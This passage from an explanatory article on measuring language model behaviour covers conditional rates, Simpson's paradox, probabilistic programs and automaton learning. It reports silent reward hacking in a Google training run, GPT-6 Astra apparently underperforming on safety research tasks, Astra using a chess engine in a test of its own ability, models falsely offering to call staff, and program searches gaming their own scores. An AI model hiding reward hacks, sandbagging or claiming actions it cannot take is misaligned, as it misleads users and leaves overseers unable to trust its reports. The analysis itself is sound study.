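| Water park, unwanted touching | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 26% → 87% |
| Water park, dispute over a spot | 57% → 100% | 95% → 73% | 82% → 87% |
| Bar, injury from a bottle | 1% → 99% | 0% → 61% | 30% → 95% |
| Restaurant, dispute over a table | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 13% → 87% |
| Park, dog injury | 2% → 91% | 2% → 0% | 16% → 70% |
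| Library, dispute over a book | 0% → 92% | 0% → 31% | 12% → 52% |
| Violence between partners, with a blade in the dialogue | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 9% |

Over the six incidents at public facilities, the average rate of false claims rises from 30% to 80% in dialogues, and it rises for each of the eight models. But the statement "false claims are more common in dialogues" has exceptions, since the rate falls in 4 of the 48 combinations of model and incident. The largest fall is for Qwen3, from 100% to 37% in the dispute over a spot.

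Dialogues about violence between partners produced far fewer false claims, even though a blade is more dangerous than an argument about a library book. Lee suggests that developers have trained models to respond to partner violence by referring people to real services, and that no such training covers water parks. The results fit this explanation, but Lee had no access to the training data. Lee also overstates the result by describing the rates for partner violence as at floor level in all eight models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims in 40% of sessions in the dialogue with the blade, and Gemma 3 did so in 40% of sessions in a second dialogue with a less dangerous weapon.

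The rate also depends on how the behaviour is labelled. "Do you want me to call the staff?" counts as a false claim because the model has no way to call anyone, but "Call the staff" doesn't. Lee argues that users might wait for help that isn't coming. Someone who regards the offer as a clumsy suggestion would use a narrower label and get lower rates.

Each condition consists of one fixed text, and running more sessions with it can't replace testing new texts. For GPT-5.6, the rates in the six dialogues at public facilities range from 0% to 100%, with an average of 44%, so the rate in one dialogue is a poor predictor of the rate in another. Lee acknowledges that a condition's rate may partly reflect its particular wording.

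### Reversing the condition

The probability of a behaviour given a condition is easy to confuse with the probability of the condition given the behaviour. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison, the accuracy of 100% for harmful advice means that whenever the judge saw a difference in harmful advice, the fine-tuned model gave more of it. The behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of pairs, so the 100% accuracy does not mean that the fine-tuned model always gives harmful advice.

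The Gemini figures show how far apart the two directions can be. The preview used a table in 13.9% of its answers. Now suppose someone finds an answer with a table and wants to know whether the preview wrote it. If the two versions wrote equal numbers of answers, the probability is

$$\frac{13.9}{13.9 + 0.7} = 95\%.$$

If the preview wrote only 1% of the answers, the probability falls to 17%, because the stable version's tables, though rare, then outnumber the preview's. The rate of tables in each version hasn't changed. The reversed rate depends on how common each version is, so a claim that includes it must also include the mix of samples.

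A company can easily make this mistake when it studies its complaints. In the medicines example, 48% of the answers without the advice are about general facts and only 6% are about symptoms. An operator who reads a random selection of these answers will mostly see harmless ones about how aspirin works. The dangerous omissions occur in 5% of the answers to prompts about symptoms (kind A), and the operator has to start from those prompts to find that rate.

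### A share of what?

A percentage can also mislead readers who mistake which group it refers to. Google published an example in October 2026 with its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's approach to the model's safety, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it at length. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

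Google researchers studied an existing small training run, not part of any production model, to learn what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. At the start of training, 11.2% of reward hacks were silent, meaning that the model took the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. That share had risen to 36.4% by the end.

Both figures are shares of the reward hacks, not of all the model's solutions, and neither describes Gemini 4 Argon itself. A reader who misses this could conclude that a new Google model secretly cheats on more than a third of its tasks. Calculating the share of solutions with a silent hack also requires knowing how common hacks were. Suppose they made up 10% of solutions at the start (an invented figure). According to the passage Cheng quotes, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the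 run. If hacks increased by the same proportion, they would make up 12.6% of solutions at the end, and silent hacks would have risen from 1.1% to 4.6% of solutions.

The silent share can rise without an increase in silent hacks. Of 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 open. If the silent hacks had stayed at 11 and the open ones had fallen to 20, the silent share would also have reached about 36%. The 26% increase suggests that the total rose, which makes this unlikely. The passage also gives a 61% fall in the frequency of words related to hacking. This figure can't be combined directly with the other two because it measures terminology, and a model may use several such words in one solution or none.

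### Rates that reverse when pooled

A difference between two conditions can reverse when a tester merges groups. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Suppose the company behind the medicines model replaces version 3.1 with version 3.2 in July, when traffic also shifts towards symptoms, as in the earlier example. The company labels 1,000 answers from each month.

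| Kind of prompt | June, version 3.1 | July, version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 475 of 500 (95%) | 651 of 700 (93%) |
| B | 120 of 300 (40%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| C | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| All | 605 of 1,000 (60.5%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) |

The new version gives the advice less often for every kind of prompt, yet its overall rate is 12 points higher. The rise comes entirely from the change in traffic. Applying version 3.2's rates to June's mix gives

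$$0.50 \times 0.93 + 0.30 \times 0.35 + 0.20 \times 0.04 = 0.578,$$

which is lower than 60.5%, as the separate rates would suggest.

Which figures to use depends on the question. An operator who wants to know how many users saw the advice in July needs the 72.5%. To decide whether version 3.2 is more cautious than version 3.1, the operator needs to compare them on the same mix of prompts, or on each kind of prompt separately.

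Dividing the samples doesn't always make a comparison fairer. A change of model version can't affect the kind of prompt, which is settled before the model answers, but it can affect the length of the answer. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, the original Qwen model wrote 496 tokens per answer on average, while the fine-tuned one wrote 68. Answers of 400 to 600 tokens would be typical for the original model and very unusual for the fine-tuned one. If a tester compared harmful advice only among those answers, the fine-tuning would have changed which answers entered the comparison, so the result wouldn't show the overall effect of fine-tuning.

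### When the condition causes the behaviour

The rates for the medicines model don't show that mentioning symptoms causes the model to recommend a doctor. People who describe symptoms may also write longer messages, sound more worried or mention a child, and the model could be responding to any of these. The rates can still be used to predict the next answer as long as users keep sending the same mix of messages. But a developer who plans to change the prompts needs to know which feature the model responds to, because changing the wrong one would have no effect.

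The best evidence comes from experiments in which the tester sets the condition and keeps everything else the same. These are much easier with language models than with people, because a tester can send both versions of a prompt to the same model as often as needed, starting a new session each time so that no sample affects the next.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. The model had to play chess in a test of "your ability", with a strong chess program available. It used the program in all 20 attempts. Hoang suspected that the model might count its tools as part of its ability, and added a definition of one's own ability as relying on one's own thinking. With the definition, Astra used the program in none of 5 attempts.

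Five attempts are too few to give a good estimate of the new rate. If the model still used the program 40% of the time, there would be about an 8% chance that it avoided the program in all five. But we can be confident that the added text lowered the rate. If the definition had no effect and 20 of the 25 attempts were going to use the program anyway, the chance that the five exceptions would be exactly the five attempts with the definition is about one in 53,000. The definition may have cleared up a misunderstanding, as Hoang suggests, or it may have worked as an instruction not to use help, and the experiment doesn't show which.

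The same reasoning applies to a test by OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. These percentages are shares of marking items, not of whole tasks. Because the tasks were otherwise matched, the framing is the likely cause of the gap. The gap doesn't establish that the model was trying to sabotage safety research. An instruction to be careful widened it by half, and thezvi also quotes a simpler explanation from Marcus Williams, that the model treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

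In Lee's study, too, the tester set the conditions, so the differences between them come from the texts. But the dialogues have more speakers than the single-speaker versions, add a structured instruction about the format of the reply, and have people talk to one another instead of to the model. Together these changes raise the rate in most cases, but the study doesn't show which of them does so. The low rates for partner violence, where the format instruction was the same, suggest that this instruction isn't enough by itself to raise the rate. Lee therefore presents the results as associations and leaves the separate causes to later experiments.

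When the condition is a method of training, changing one thing at a time is expensive, but a comparison run can help. In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google also reports that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the model's written reasoning. This makes it much more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run, rather than something that happens in any long training run.

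### How finely to divide

Finer conditions give better predictions if the rate of the behaviour differs between them. Suppose half the questions of kind B involve a prescription medicine, and the model gives the advice for 70% of these but only 10% of the others, so the average is still 40%. Reporting the two rates separately lowers the expected log loss for the whole model from 0.49 to 0.40 bits per sample. If the tester instead divided kind B by the day of the week, and the day made no difference, the expected loss would stay at 0.49 bits.

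In practice the tester has to estimate every rate, and each division leaves fewer samples for each rate. The error in the estimates adds roughly $0.72 \times K/N$ bits to the expected loss, where $K$ is the number of conditions and $N$ the total number of samples. With 1,000 samples, going from three conditions to four adds less than 0.001 bits, so dividing kind B by type of medicine is clearly worthwhile. With 200 conditions, the error would add about 0.14 bits, more than that division saves. The formula is approximate and becomes unreliable when a condition has only a handful of samples. If none of five samples shows the behaviour, the estimated rate is zero, and the log loss becomes infinite if a later sample does show it.

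A tester who tries many divisions and reports the one with the largest gap will also exaggerate that gap, for the same reason that searching for differences between identical models produces false ones. Pope and colleagues' remedy works here too. The tester can choose the conditions on one set of prompts and measure the rates on another.

People or software must also be able to apply the division correctly. Suppose a classifier sorts the medicines prompts and labels 10% of kind A prompts as kind B, and 10% of kind B prompts as kind A. The prompts labelled kind B would then include some about symptoms, and their measured rate would be 49% instead of 40%. The measured rate for kind A would fall from 95% to 92%. Very fine conditions tend to be harder to tell apart, so such errors may cancel some of the benefit of adding them.

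A list of conditional rates works best when every prompt falls under exactly one condition. Suppose the medicines model gives the advice in 95% of answers about symptoms, and in 30% of answers to users who ask for a brief reply. The list then gives two different rates for a user who describes symptoms and asks for a brief reply. If half of all prompts describe symptoms, a tenth ask for a brief reply and 2% do both, the rate for prompts that do both could be anything from 0% to 100% without contradicting either figure. The tester can measure that combination separately, but ten yes-or-no conditions already have 1,024 combinations, and most would have few samples or none. Predicting the rates for those requires a rule for how the conditions combine.

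## Can a program that returns probabilities describe how a model behaves?

A program can supply the missing rule for combining conditions, because it has to return one answer for every case. For the medicines model, it must specify what happens when a user describes symptoms and also asks for a brief reply. The specified behaviour may be wrong, but it is a definite prediction that a tester can check against samples.

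A probabilistic program makes random choices, or returns probabilities, and so defines a distribution over outputs. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) repeats a common definition of one as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition on observations, that is, keep only the runs that agree with them.

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a four-line example. The program tosses two fair coins, discards every run in which both land tails, and returns the results. The three remaining outcomes each have a probability of 1/3. In the runs that are kept, each coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, but these two rates leave out the most useful fact, that if one coin landed tails, the other must have landed heads.

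### Memory, order and dependence

So far, each answer in the medicines example has been independent of the others. Now suppose that a user asks several questions in one conversation, and the model is half as likely to advise seeing a doctor if it did so in its previous answer. The following Python program describes this invented behaviour.

```python
def conversation(kinds):
    rate = {"A": 0.95, "B": 0.40, "C": 0.05}
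    advised, answers = False, []
    for kind in kinds:
        p = rate[kind] * (0.5 if advised else 1.0)
        advised = random() < p
        answers.append(advised)
    return answers
```

The input lists the kinds of question in the order the user asks them. `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, so the sixth line sets `advised` to true with probability `p`. The variable keeps that value for the next turn.

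Suppose a user describes symptoms (kind A) and then asks two questions about combining medicines (kind B). The probability that the first and third answers include the advice and the second does not is

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.20) \times 0.40 = 0.304.$$

The rate for the second answer is 0.20 because the first answer included the advice. It returns to 0.40 for the third because the second answer didn't. Without memory, the three conditional rates would give this conversation a probability of $0.95 \times 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.228$. They are much less accurate when all three answers include the advice, giving a probability of 0.152 when the true figure is 0.038.

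The order of the questions matters too. A question about symptoms gets the advice 95% of the time if it comes first, but 76% of the time if it follows a question about combining medicines. An operator worried about missing advice would want to know this, but the plain list of rates doesn't show it.

We can also use the program to answer questions that nobody had in mind when writing it. For example, adding up the probabilities of the possible conversations shows that when exactly one of the three answers includes the advice, it is the first answer 94% of the time.

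A long enough list of conditional rates could hold the same information. If there were three kinds of question and the advice depended only on the current question and the previous answer, the list would need six rates. If the advice could depend on everything earlier in the conversation, the tenth turn alone would need about 30 million, one for each combination of questions and earlier answers. The program needs only four numbers because it assumes that nothing before the previous answer matters and that the advice halves the next rate for every kind of question. Both assumptions could be false for a real model.

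### Fixed code can describe random behaviour

Code can describe a random model without making random draws. We could delete the sixth line of the program above and return `p` instead. The new program would contain no randomness, but it would still describe a random model because the number it returns is a probability. The exact rule for the medicines model also made no random draws, but it described the model badly because it returned a behaviour instead of a probability.

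*Maximum a Posteriori Estimation by Search in Probabilistic Programs* (2015) defines a probabilistic program as a "stateful deterministic computation". The program returns a distribution, waits for a value drawn from it, and continues. Language models work in much the same way, since the network computes the token probabilities and a separate step draws the token.

In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) search for programs that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They require the programs to be deterministic, so they reject any that return different probabilities for the same input, for instance because they call a random number generator. Such a program would get a different score on each run, and the search could keep it because of one lucky score. With the checks switched off, up to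 17.8% of accepted programs broke this rule.

Deterministic programs that return a behaviour can still help explain single answers. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to 400 puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. They drew ten answers per puzzle from Qwen3.5-27B, and ten at each of three levels of reasoning effort from GPT-OSS-120B. For each wrong answer, they used a language model to generate small edits to a correct program, and kept any edited program that produced exactly that answer. They found such a program for 51.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and for between 54% and 63% of GPT-OSS-120B's, depending on the level of effort.

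Each of these programs gives a rule that might have produced one sample, but not the probability that the model will follow that rule again. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) points out that a probabilistic program can represent a distribution over many deterministic programs, so it can include that probability. If six of a model's ten answers to a puzzle matched one rule and four matched another, a tester could write a program that picks the first rule with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.4.

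### Rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies probabilistic programs to the behaviour of real language models. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, to produce Python programs that predict a player's moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The researchers all worked at Google, whose Gemini models were among the players.

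Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The opponents were 15 bots with exploitable habits. Seven followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own previous move. The other eight tracked the player's habits and played to beat the move they predicted. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

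The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They played in November and December 2025, at temperature 0.5 with their default amount of reasoning. They are now about a year old, and current models may play quite differently.

The programs all have the same form. After round $t$, a program takes the player's move $a_t$, the opponent's move $a^o_t$, the reward $r_t$ and a stored state $h_t$, along with up to ten adjustable numbers $\theta$. It returns a probability for each of the player's possible next moves and an updated state:

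$$(\hat p_{t+1},\, h_{t+1}) = \phi(a_t, a^o_t, r_t, h_t, \theta).$$

Strictly, the code returns three logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The state serves the same purpose as the variable `advised` in the medicines program, but can hold much more, such as a running record of the opponent's habits.

The search works as follows:

1. Start with a template that gives rock, paper and scissors a probability of 1/3 each. According to game theory, this is also how a perfectly rational player would play.
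2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash some earlier programs with their scores, and ask it to propose changes to one of them.
3. Fit the adjustable numbers of the new program by gradient descent, which changes them step by step to make the player's actual moves more probable.
4. Score the program for fit and for simplicity, and use the better programs as material for further changes.

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar search on a learning task with three species, and found programs that beat the best existing models of each. Wang and colleagues added the score for simplicity, ran the search on half of the games and kept the other half for evaluation.

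### Normalised likelihood

Wang and colleagues measure fit by normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program gave to the moves the player made. If $p_t$ is the probability for the move in round $t$, and there are $n$ moves, then

$$\text{normalised likelihood} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n} = e^{-\text{log loss}}.$$

A higher score is better, and the template scores 1/3 for any player. In the medicines example, the three-answer conversation with a probability of 0.304 has a normalised likelihood of $0.304^{1/3} = 0.67$. The rates without memory score 0.61 on the same conversation.

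Wang and colleagues evaluated programs with two-fold cross-validation. They divided the evaluation games into two halves, fitted a program's numbers on one half and scored it on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the scores. This keeps a program from gaining by fitting its numbers to quirks of the games it is scored on.

One of the programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, but this doesn't mean it predicted 49% of the moves correctly. A program that gave the actual move a probability of 0.8 in half the rounds and 0.3 in the other half would get about the same score. The score also doesn't show how much the program misses, because the best possible score depends on how random the player is. Suppose a player always makes its favourite move with probability 0.8 and each of the two others with probability 0.1. Even a perfect description of this player would score only 0.53.

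Wang and colleagues compared the programs' scores with those of two other kinds of model. One was a hand-made model from behavioural game theory, which studies how people really play games. They extended it to keep separate scores for all 81 combinations of both players' last two moves. The other was a recurrent neural network, a flexible learner with a memory, whose workings are hard to interpret.

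| Player | Programs against the hand-made model | Programs against the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People | Better | About equal |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Better | About equal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Better | Better |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better | Better |
| GPT-5.1 | Better | Better |

These results are impressive for short, readable programs. The comparison with the network suggests that the programs capture most of what is easy to predict in the moves. But the network was small, with layers of 8 or 16 units, so a larger one might predict more. For every method, Wang and colleagues reported the best of three attempts as judged on the evaluation games, which makes all the scores slightly too high.

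A tester can check the program more directly when the player is a language model. The tester can send the model the same game history 100 times, in separate sessions, and compare how often it plays rock, paper and scissors with the program's probabilities. This would show how much of the remaining error comes from the model's randomness. The test wouldn't work on a person, who would remember the earlier attempts.

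### Trading fit for simplicity

The search produced many programs with similar scores, some much longer than others. To measure complexity, Wang and colleagues used Halstead effort, an estimate from software engineering of the work needed to understand a piece of code. It counts operators, such as `=` and `*`, and operands, such as variables and numbers. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the numbers of distinct ones, then

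$$\text{effort} = \frac{\eta_1}{2} \cdot \frac{N_2}{\eta_2} \times (N_1 + N_2)\log_2(\eta_1 + \eta_2).$$

The line `p = rate * 0.5` has two operators and three operands, all distinct, so its effort is 11.6. Effort is only a rough guide to readability. Renaming `opponent_model` to `x` throughout a program would leave its effort unchanged, but most people would find the program harder to follow.

Wang and colleagues discarded any program if another had a better fit and was no more complex. From the rest, they chose the simplest program whose normalised likelihood was within 0.005 of the best.

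The gap of 0.005 between a program that scores 0.491 and one that scores 0.486 is a difference of about 1% per move, which adds up. Over a game of 300 rounds, the better program would typically give the player's whole sequence of moves about 20 times the probability that the other program gives it. With tens of thousands of moves, one could easily tell the two apart. Choosing the simpler program gives up some accuracy, which seems reasonable when the aim is to read the program.

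The simpler program may leave out something important. In the medicines example, suppose many conversations each have one question about symptoms followed by two about combining medicines. The table compares four descriptions of these conversations.

| Description | Normalised likelihood |
|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.500 |
| One rate for each kind of question (95%, 40%, 40%) | 0.617 |
| One rate for each turn (95%, 21%, 36%) | 0.635 |
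| The program with memory | 0.639 |

The last two differ by only 0.004. Under the 0.005 rule, a tester who considered the three rates by turn simpler would choose them and leave out the memory, which is real in this invented case. The mistake would show up when users asked their questions in a different order. If the question about symptoms came second, the rates by turn would score 0.30, which is worse than guessing 50% every time, while the program with memory would score 0.58.

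### What the chosen programs contain

All five chosen programs combine a table of values with an opponent model. The table records how well each move has worked. For every player except GPT-OSS-120B, it has a separate entry for each combination of both players' previous moves. The opponent model records the opponent's habits, which the program uses to predict the opponent's next move. The size of the opponent model differs between programs.

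| Program for | Size of opponent model | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 3 × 3 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous move |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 × 3 × 3 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves |

The bot that usually plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation plays each move about a third of the time over a long game, so the overall frequencies don't show the rotation. The 3 × 3 table of consecutive moves shows that paper nearly always follows rock.

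The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner. GPT-OSS-120B won less often as its games went on. Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' success to modelling the opponent in more complex ways.

That explanation is plausible, but the sizes are weaker evidence for it than they look. The human program also uses its three numbers to look up entries in the table of values, and it gives extra weight to recent moves. If that weight is high, the three numbers mostly record the opponent's last move, so the program could learn to beat the rotating bot without a 3 × 3 table.

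People and models also played under different conditions. Every prompt to a language model contained the full history of the game, while people saw the result of each round and had to remember the rest. A larger opponent model may therefore partly reflect having a written record. The human program also has a single set of numbers for all 411 people, so it describes an average player. Wang and colleagues expect expert players to model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

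A better way to compare the players is to test each program on the others' moves, as Wang and colleagues did. They first refitted the numbers to each player, so that the test compared the structure of the programs. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's players well. The reported gaps from the best score were zero on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, 0.005 on Flash's and 0.017 on GPT-5.1's. The human program predicted the language models less well than their own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people less well than the human program did. This is good evidence that people and these models played differently, and it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code.

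Wang and colleagues also replayed the recorded games and drew moves from the programs' probabilities. The resulting win rates were close to the real ones, especially against the bots with fixed patterns. However, each prediction started from the real history, so errors could not build up as they might if a program played a whole game by itself.

When the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by ten, the score of the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.491 to 0.462. This drop is almost six times the 0.005 difference they allowed when choosing between programs, though they call it relatively minor. The program may have missed something about how Flash responds to payoffs, or Flash may have played less predictably.

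### Prediction and mechanism

A program can predict a model's moves without working the way the model does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their programs as hypotheses, but the readable variable names make it easy to forget. In the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, a number named `perseverance_bias` raises or lowers the score of the player's previous move. The name suggests a habit of repeating moves, but fitting could make the number negative, and the same line would then describe a habit of switching.

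When many programs fit almost equally well, any one of them is less convincing as an explanation. To see which ideas recur, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the best programs for people's behaviour and for Gemini 2.5 Pro's at each level of complexity. Most of the programs that fitted well contained an opponent model, and nearly all learned values from rewards. This is somewhat reassuring, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs, often by editing earlier ones, so they are not independent and may share its biases. Even a single output can have several explanations. For the wrong human answers they could reproduce, LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs per answer.

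The best way to choose between such programs is to find a situation in which they make different predictions. Kwon and colleagues describe such a situation in a task where people choose among three options and the best option changes every 15 trials. The standard model attributes differences between people to how strongly they react to good and bad surprises, while a program found by the researchers' search attributes them to how quickly people forget the options they haven't chosen. The program predicts that after a change, the longer people have ignored the new best option, the slower they will be to choose it. With a language model, a tester could write the relevant histories into prompts and check this kind of prediction the same day. *RevengeBench* (2026) lets the learner run such tests by designing opponents to probe the player it is trying to describe.

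### Scores that are too good

A high likelihood can also come from an error in the program. Suppose a faulty program for the medicines model gives a probability of 0.9 both to an answer with the advice and to an answer without it. Every conversation with three answers then gets a probability of 0.73. On the earlier example, this is higher than the correct program's 0.304, but only because the two probabilities add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

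Such errors occur in practice. Kwon and colleagues tested GeCCo, an earlier method in which the language model can edit the code that computes the score. In each of three tasks, only three of its five final programs were valid. Some of the invalid programs returned probabilities that did not sum to one, and some used the choice they were supposed to predict. In one experiment with their own method, turning off the validity checks improved the average score from 221 to 199 (lower is better), but the score varied far more between runs. They suggest that invalid programs caused some of the apparent improvement. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) describes how programs can distort their scores more directly, because some probabilistic programming languages let a program add any value to its own score.

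The set-up in Wang and colleagues' study rules out the simplest of these errors. A program must return its prediction before it receives the next move, and the softmax makes the three probabilities sum to one.

### From three moves to free text

Rock, paper and scissors are the only moves in the game, so three probabilities describe everything a player might do next. A model can write too many different answers to list this way, so the medicines program reduces each answer to a label for whether it includes the advice. It can be an excellent description of that behaviour without covering whether the answers are accurate or polite. Its inputs also need more preparation, because a person or a classifier has to decide which kind of question a user has asked, whereas a move in the game is already a symbol that code can use.

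The list of outputs doesn't have to be finite if they follow a grammar. Stanek and Murali (2026), in *Stochastic Summaries*, use short probabilistic programs to summarise collections of tree-shaped data. One example generates nested expressions of any size. Each call to the function returns a single symbol, an empty expression or a pair of smaller expressions, which it produces by calling itself twice. The program has only four probabilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$. In their example, the probability of a pair in which both parts are the symbol A is

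$$(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_4)\,\bigl[\theta_1\bigl(\theta_2 + (1-\theta_2)\theta_3\bigr)\bigr]^2.$$

The first two factors are the probability of choosing a pair, and the squared bracket is the probability of producing A twice. The bracket is a sum because the program can produce A in two ways. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the result is 0.035.

A program like this could suit a language model that writes structured output, such as database queries or commands to other software. It is much less suitable for ordinary prose. Two answers that both tell a user to see a doctor may share no sentence structure, so a program would need very many branches to cover every way of giving that advice.

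## Can a probabilistic description be recovered from queries alone?

Someone who doesn't know how a model's answers depend on one another can't write a program that describes them. Software can instead search for such a program by sending inputs to the model and recording its outputs. Much of the research on this problem is on recovering automata, which are simpler than programs and easier to search for.

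### An automaton with two states

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) has a fixed number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the current state and the symbol together determine the next state.

In the invented medicines example, the program with memory contains a small PDFA. The model is half as likely to advise seeing a doctor if its previous answer did. Suppose a user asks only about combining medicines (kind B). Each answer either includes the advice (Y) or omits it (N).

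| State | Probability of Y | Probability of N | Next state after Y | Next state after N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |

"Deterministic" refers only to the transitions. The automaton draws each symbol at random, but anyone who knows the symbols also knows every state along the way. If $\pi(q)$ is the distribution in state $q$ and $\tau(q,\sigma)$ is the state that follows symbol $\sigma$, then

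$$P(\sigma_1 \dots \sigma_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(q_{t-1})(\sigma_t), \qquad q_t = \tau(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

For YNY this gives $0.40 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 = 0.128$. If Y could lead to either state at random, we would add up the probabilities of all possible paths. The full definition also has an end-of-sequence symbol, which the example leaves out.

In this example the last answer determines the state, so a table of rates by previous answer would work as well as the automaton. But suppose Y switches to the other state and N leaves the state unchanged. The state then depends on whether the number of Ys so far is odd or even. After a long run of Ns, the last few answers no longer determine the state, but the automaton still needs only two states.

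### Filling in a table

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, recovers automata that accept or reject strings. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts it to language models. This version needs the model's probability for the last token of any sequence, given the tokens before it. It uses these conditional probabilities because the probabilities of whole sequences shrink towards zero with length, which would make all long sequences look alike.

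The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each prefix (the start of a sequence) and a column for each suffix (a continuation). Each entry is the probability of the suffix's last token, given everything before it. At first there is one row, for the empty prefix, and one column for each token and for the end symbol.
2. Treat two rows as matching if none of their entries differ by more than a tolerance $t$, usually 0.1. Extend each prefix by one token, and add the result as a new row if it matches no existing row.
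3. If two rows match, but stop matching when the same token is added to both prefixes, add a column that separates them.
4. Group matching rows into states and build an automaton from them.
5. Draw sequences from the model and from the automaton, and compare the next-token probabilities after every prefix. If any differ by more than $t$, that sequence is a counterexample. Add all its prefixes to the table and go back to step 2. If there is no counterexample, stop.

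Suppose the medicines model halves its rate only after two Ys in a row. In the first table, the prefixes Y and N match the empty prefix, because the next answer includes the advice with probability 0.40 after all three. The algorithm therefore builds an automaton with one state and a constant rate of 0.40. The comparison in step 5 shows that the model's rate after YY is 0.20, so Y and YY become rows. The empty prefix and Y still match on the next answer, but adding a Y to each gives rates of 0.40 and 0.20, so step 3 adds a column.

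| Prefix | Probability that the next answer is Y | Probability of Y after one more Y |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| YY | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three rows now differ, so the automaton has three states, which is correct.

The comparison in step 5 replaces an exact check of every possible sequence. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes that check as almost always infeasible in practice. Random sampling guarantees only that the result is probably right about most sequences. Weiss and colleagues used at most 500 samples per check. If only one sequence in 1,000 reaches a state, 500 samples would miss it 61% of the time. In most runs they also skipped tokens with a probability below 0.01, to avoid filling the automaton with unimportant states. Both limits make the method a poor way to look for rare behaviour.

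### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the algorithm on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common in language modelling before transformers. They trained some of the networks on text generated by known automata to check whether the algorithm recovered the right structure.

For comparison, they ran ALERGIA, an older method that uses only samples. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) explains that methods of this family arrange the samples in a tree of prefixes and then repeatedly merge its states into a compact automaton. They also compared against n-grams, which predict the next token from the last few. The table shows three languages that no n-gram can capture, because the next token may depend on something arbitrarily far back. The error is the share of positions where the description and the network disagree about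 the most likely next token.

| States in the true automaton | Weiss and colleagues | ALERGIA, 500,000 samples | Best n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 states, 0% error | 56 states, 0.4% error | 12.9% error |
| 5 | 5 states, 0% error | 25 states, 2.3% error | 12.0% error |
| 4 | 4 states, 0% error | 47 states, 2.0% error | 18.9% error |

ALERGIA's predictions were nearly as good, but its automata were about five to twelve times too large, so a reader would learn much less from them about how the network's output depends on its history.

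The algorithm did worse on more realistic data. On six of the ten languages that Weiss and colleagues took from a prediction competition, its error was between 30% and 65%, compared with 8% to 44% for n-grams built from five million samples. On these six, it reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes without passing the check in step 5. The largest alphabet among the ten had 60 symbols, while a current language model may have 100,000 tokens. The first table for such a model would have 100,000 columns, and step 2 would immediately have to check 100,000 extended prefixes.

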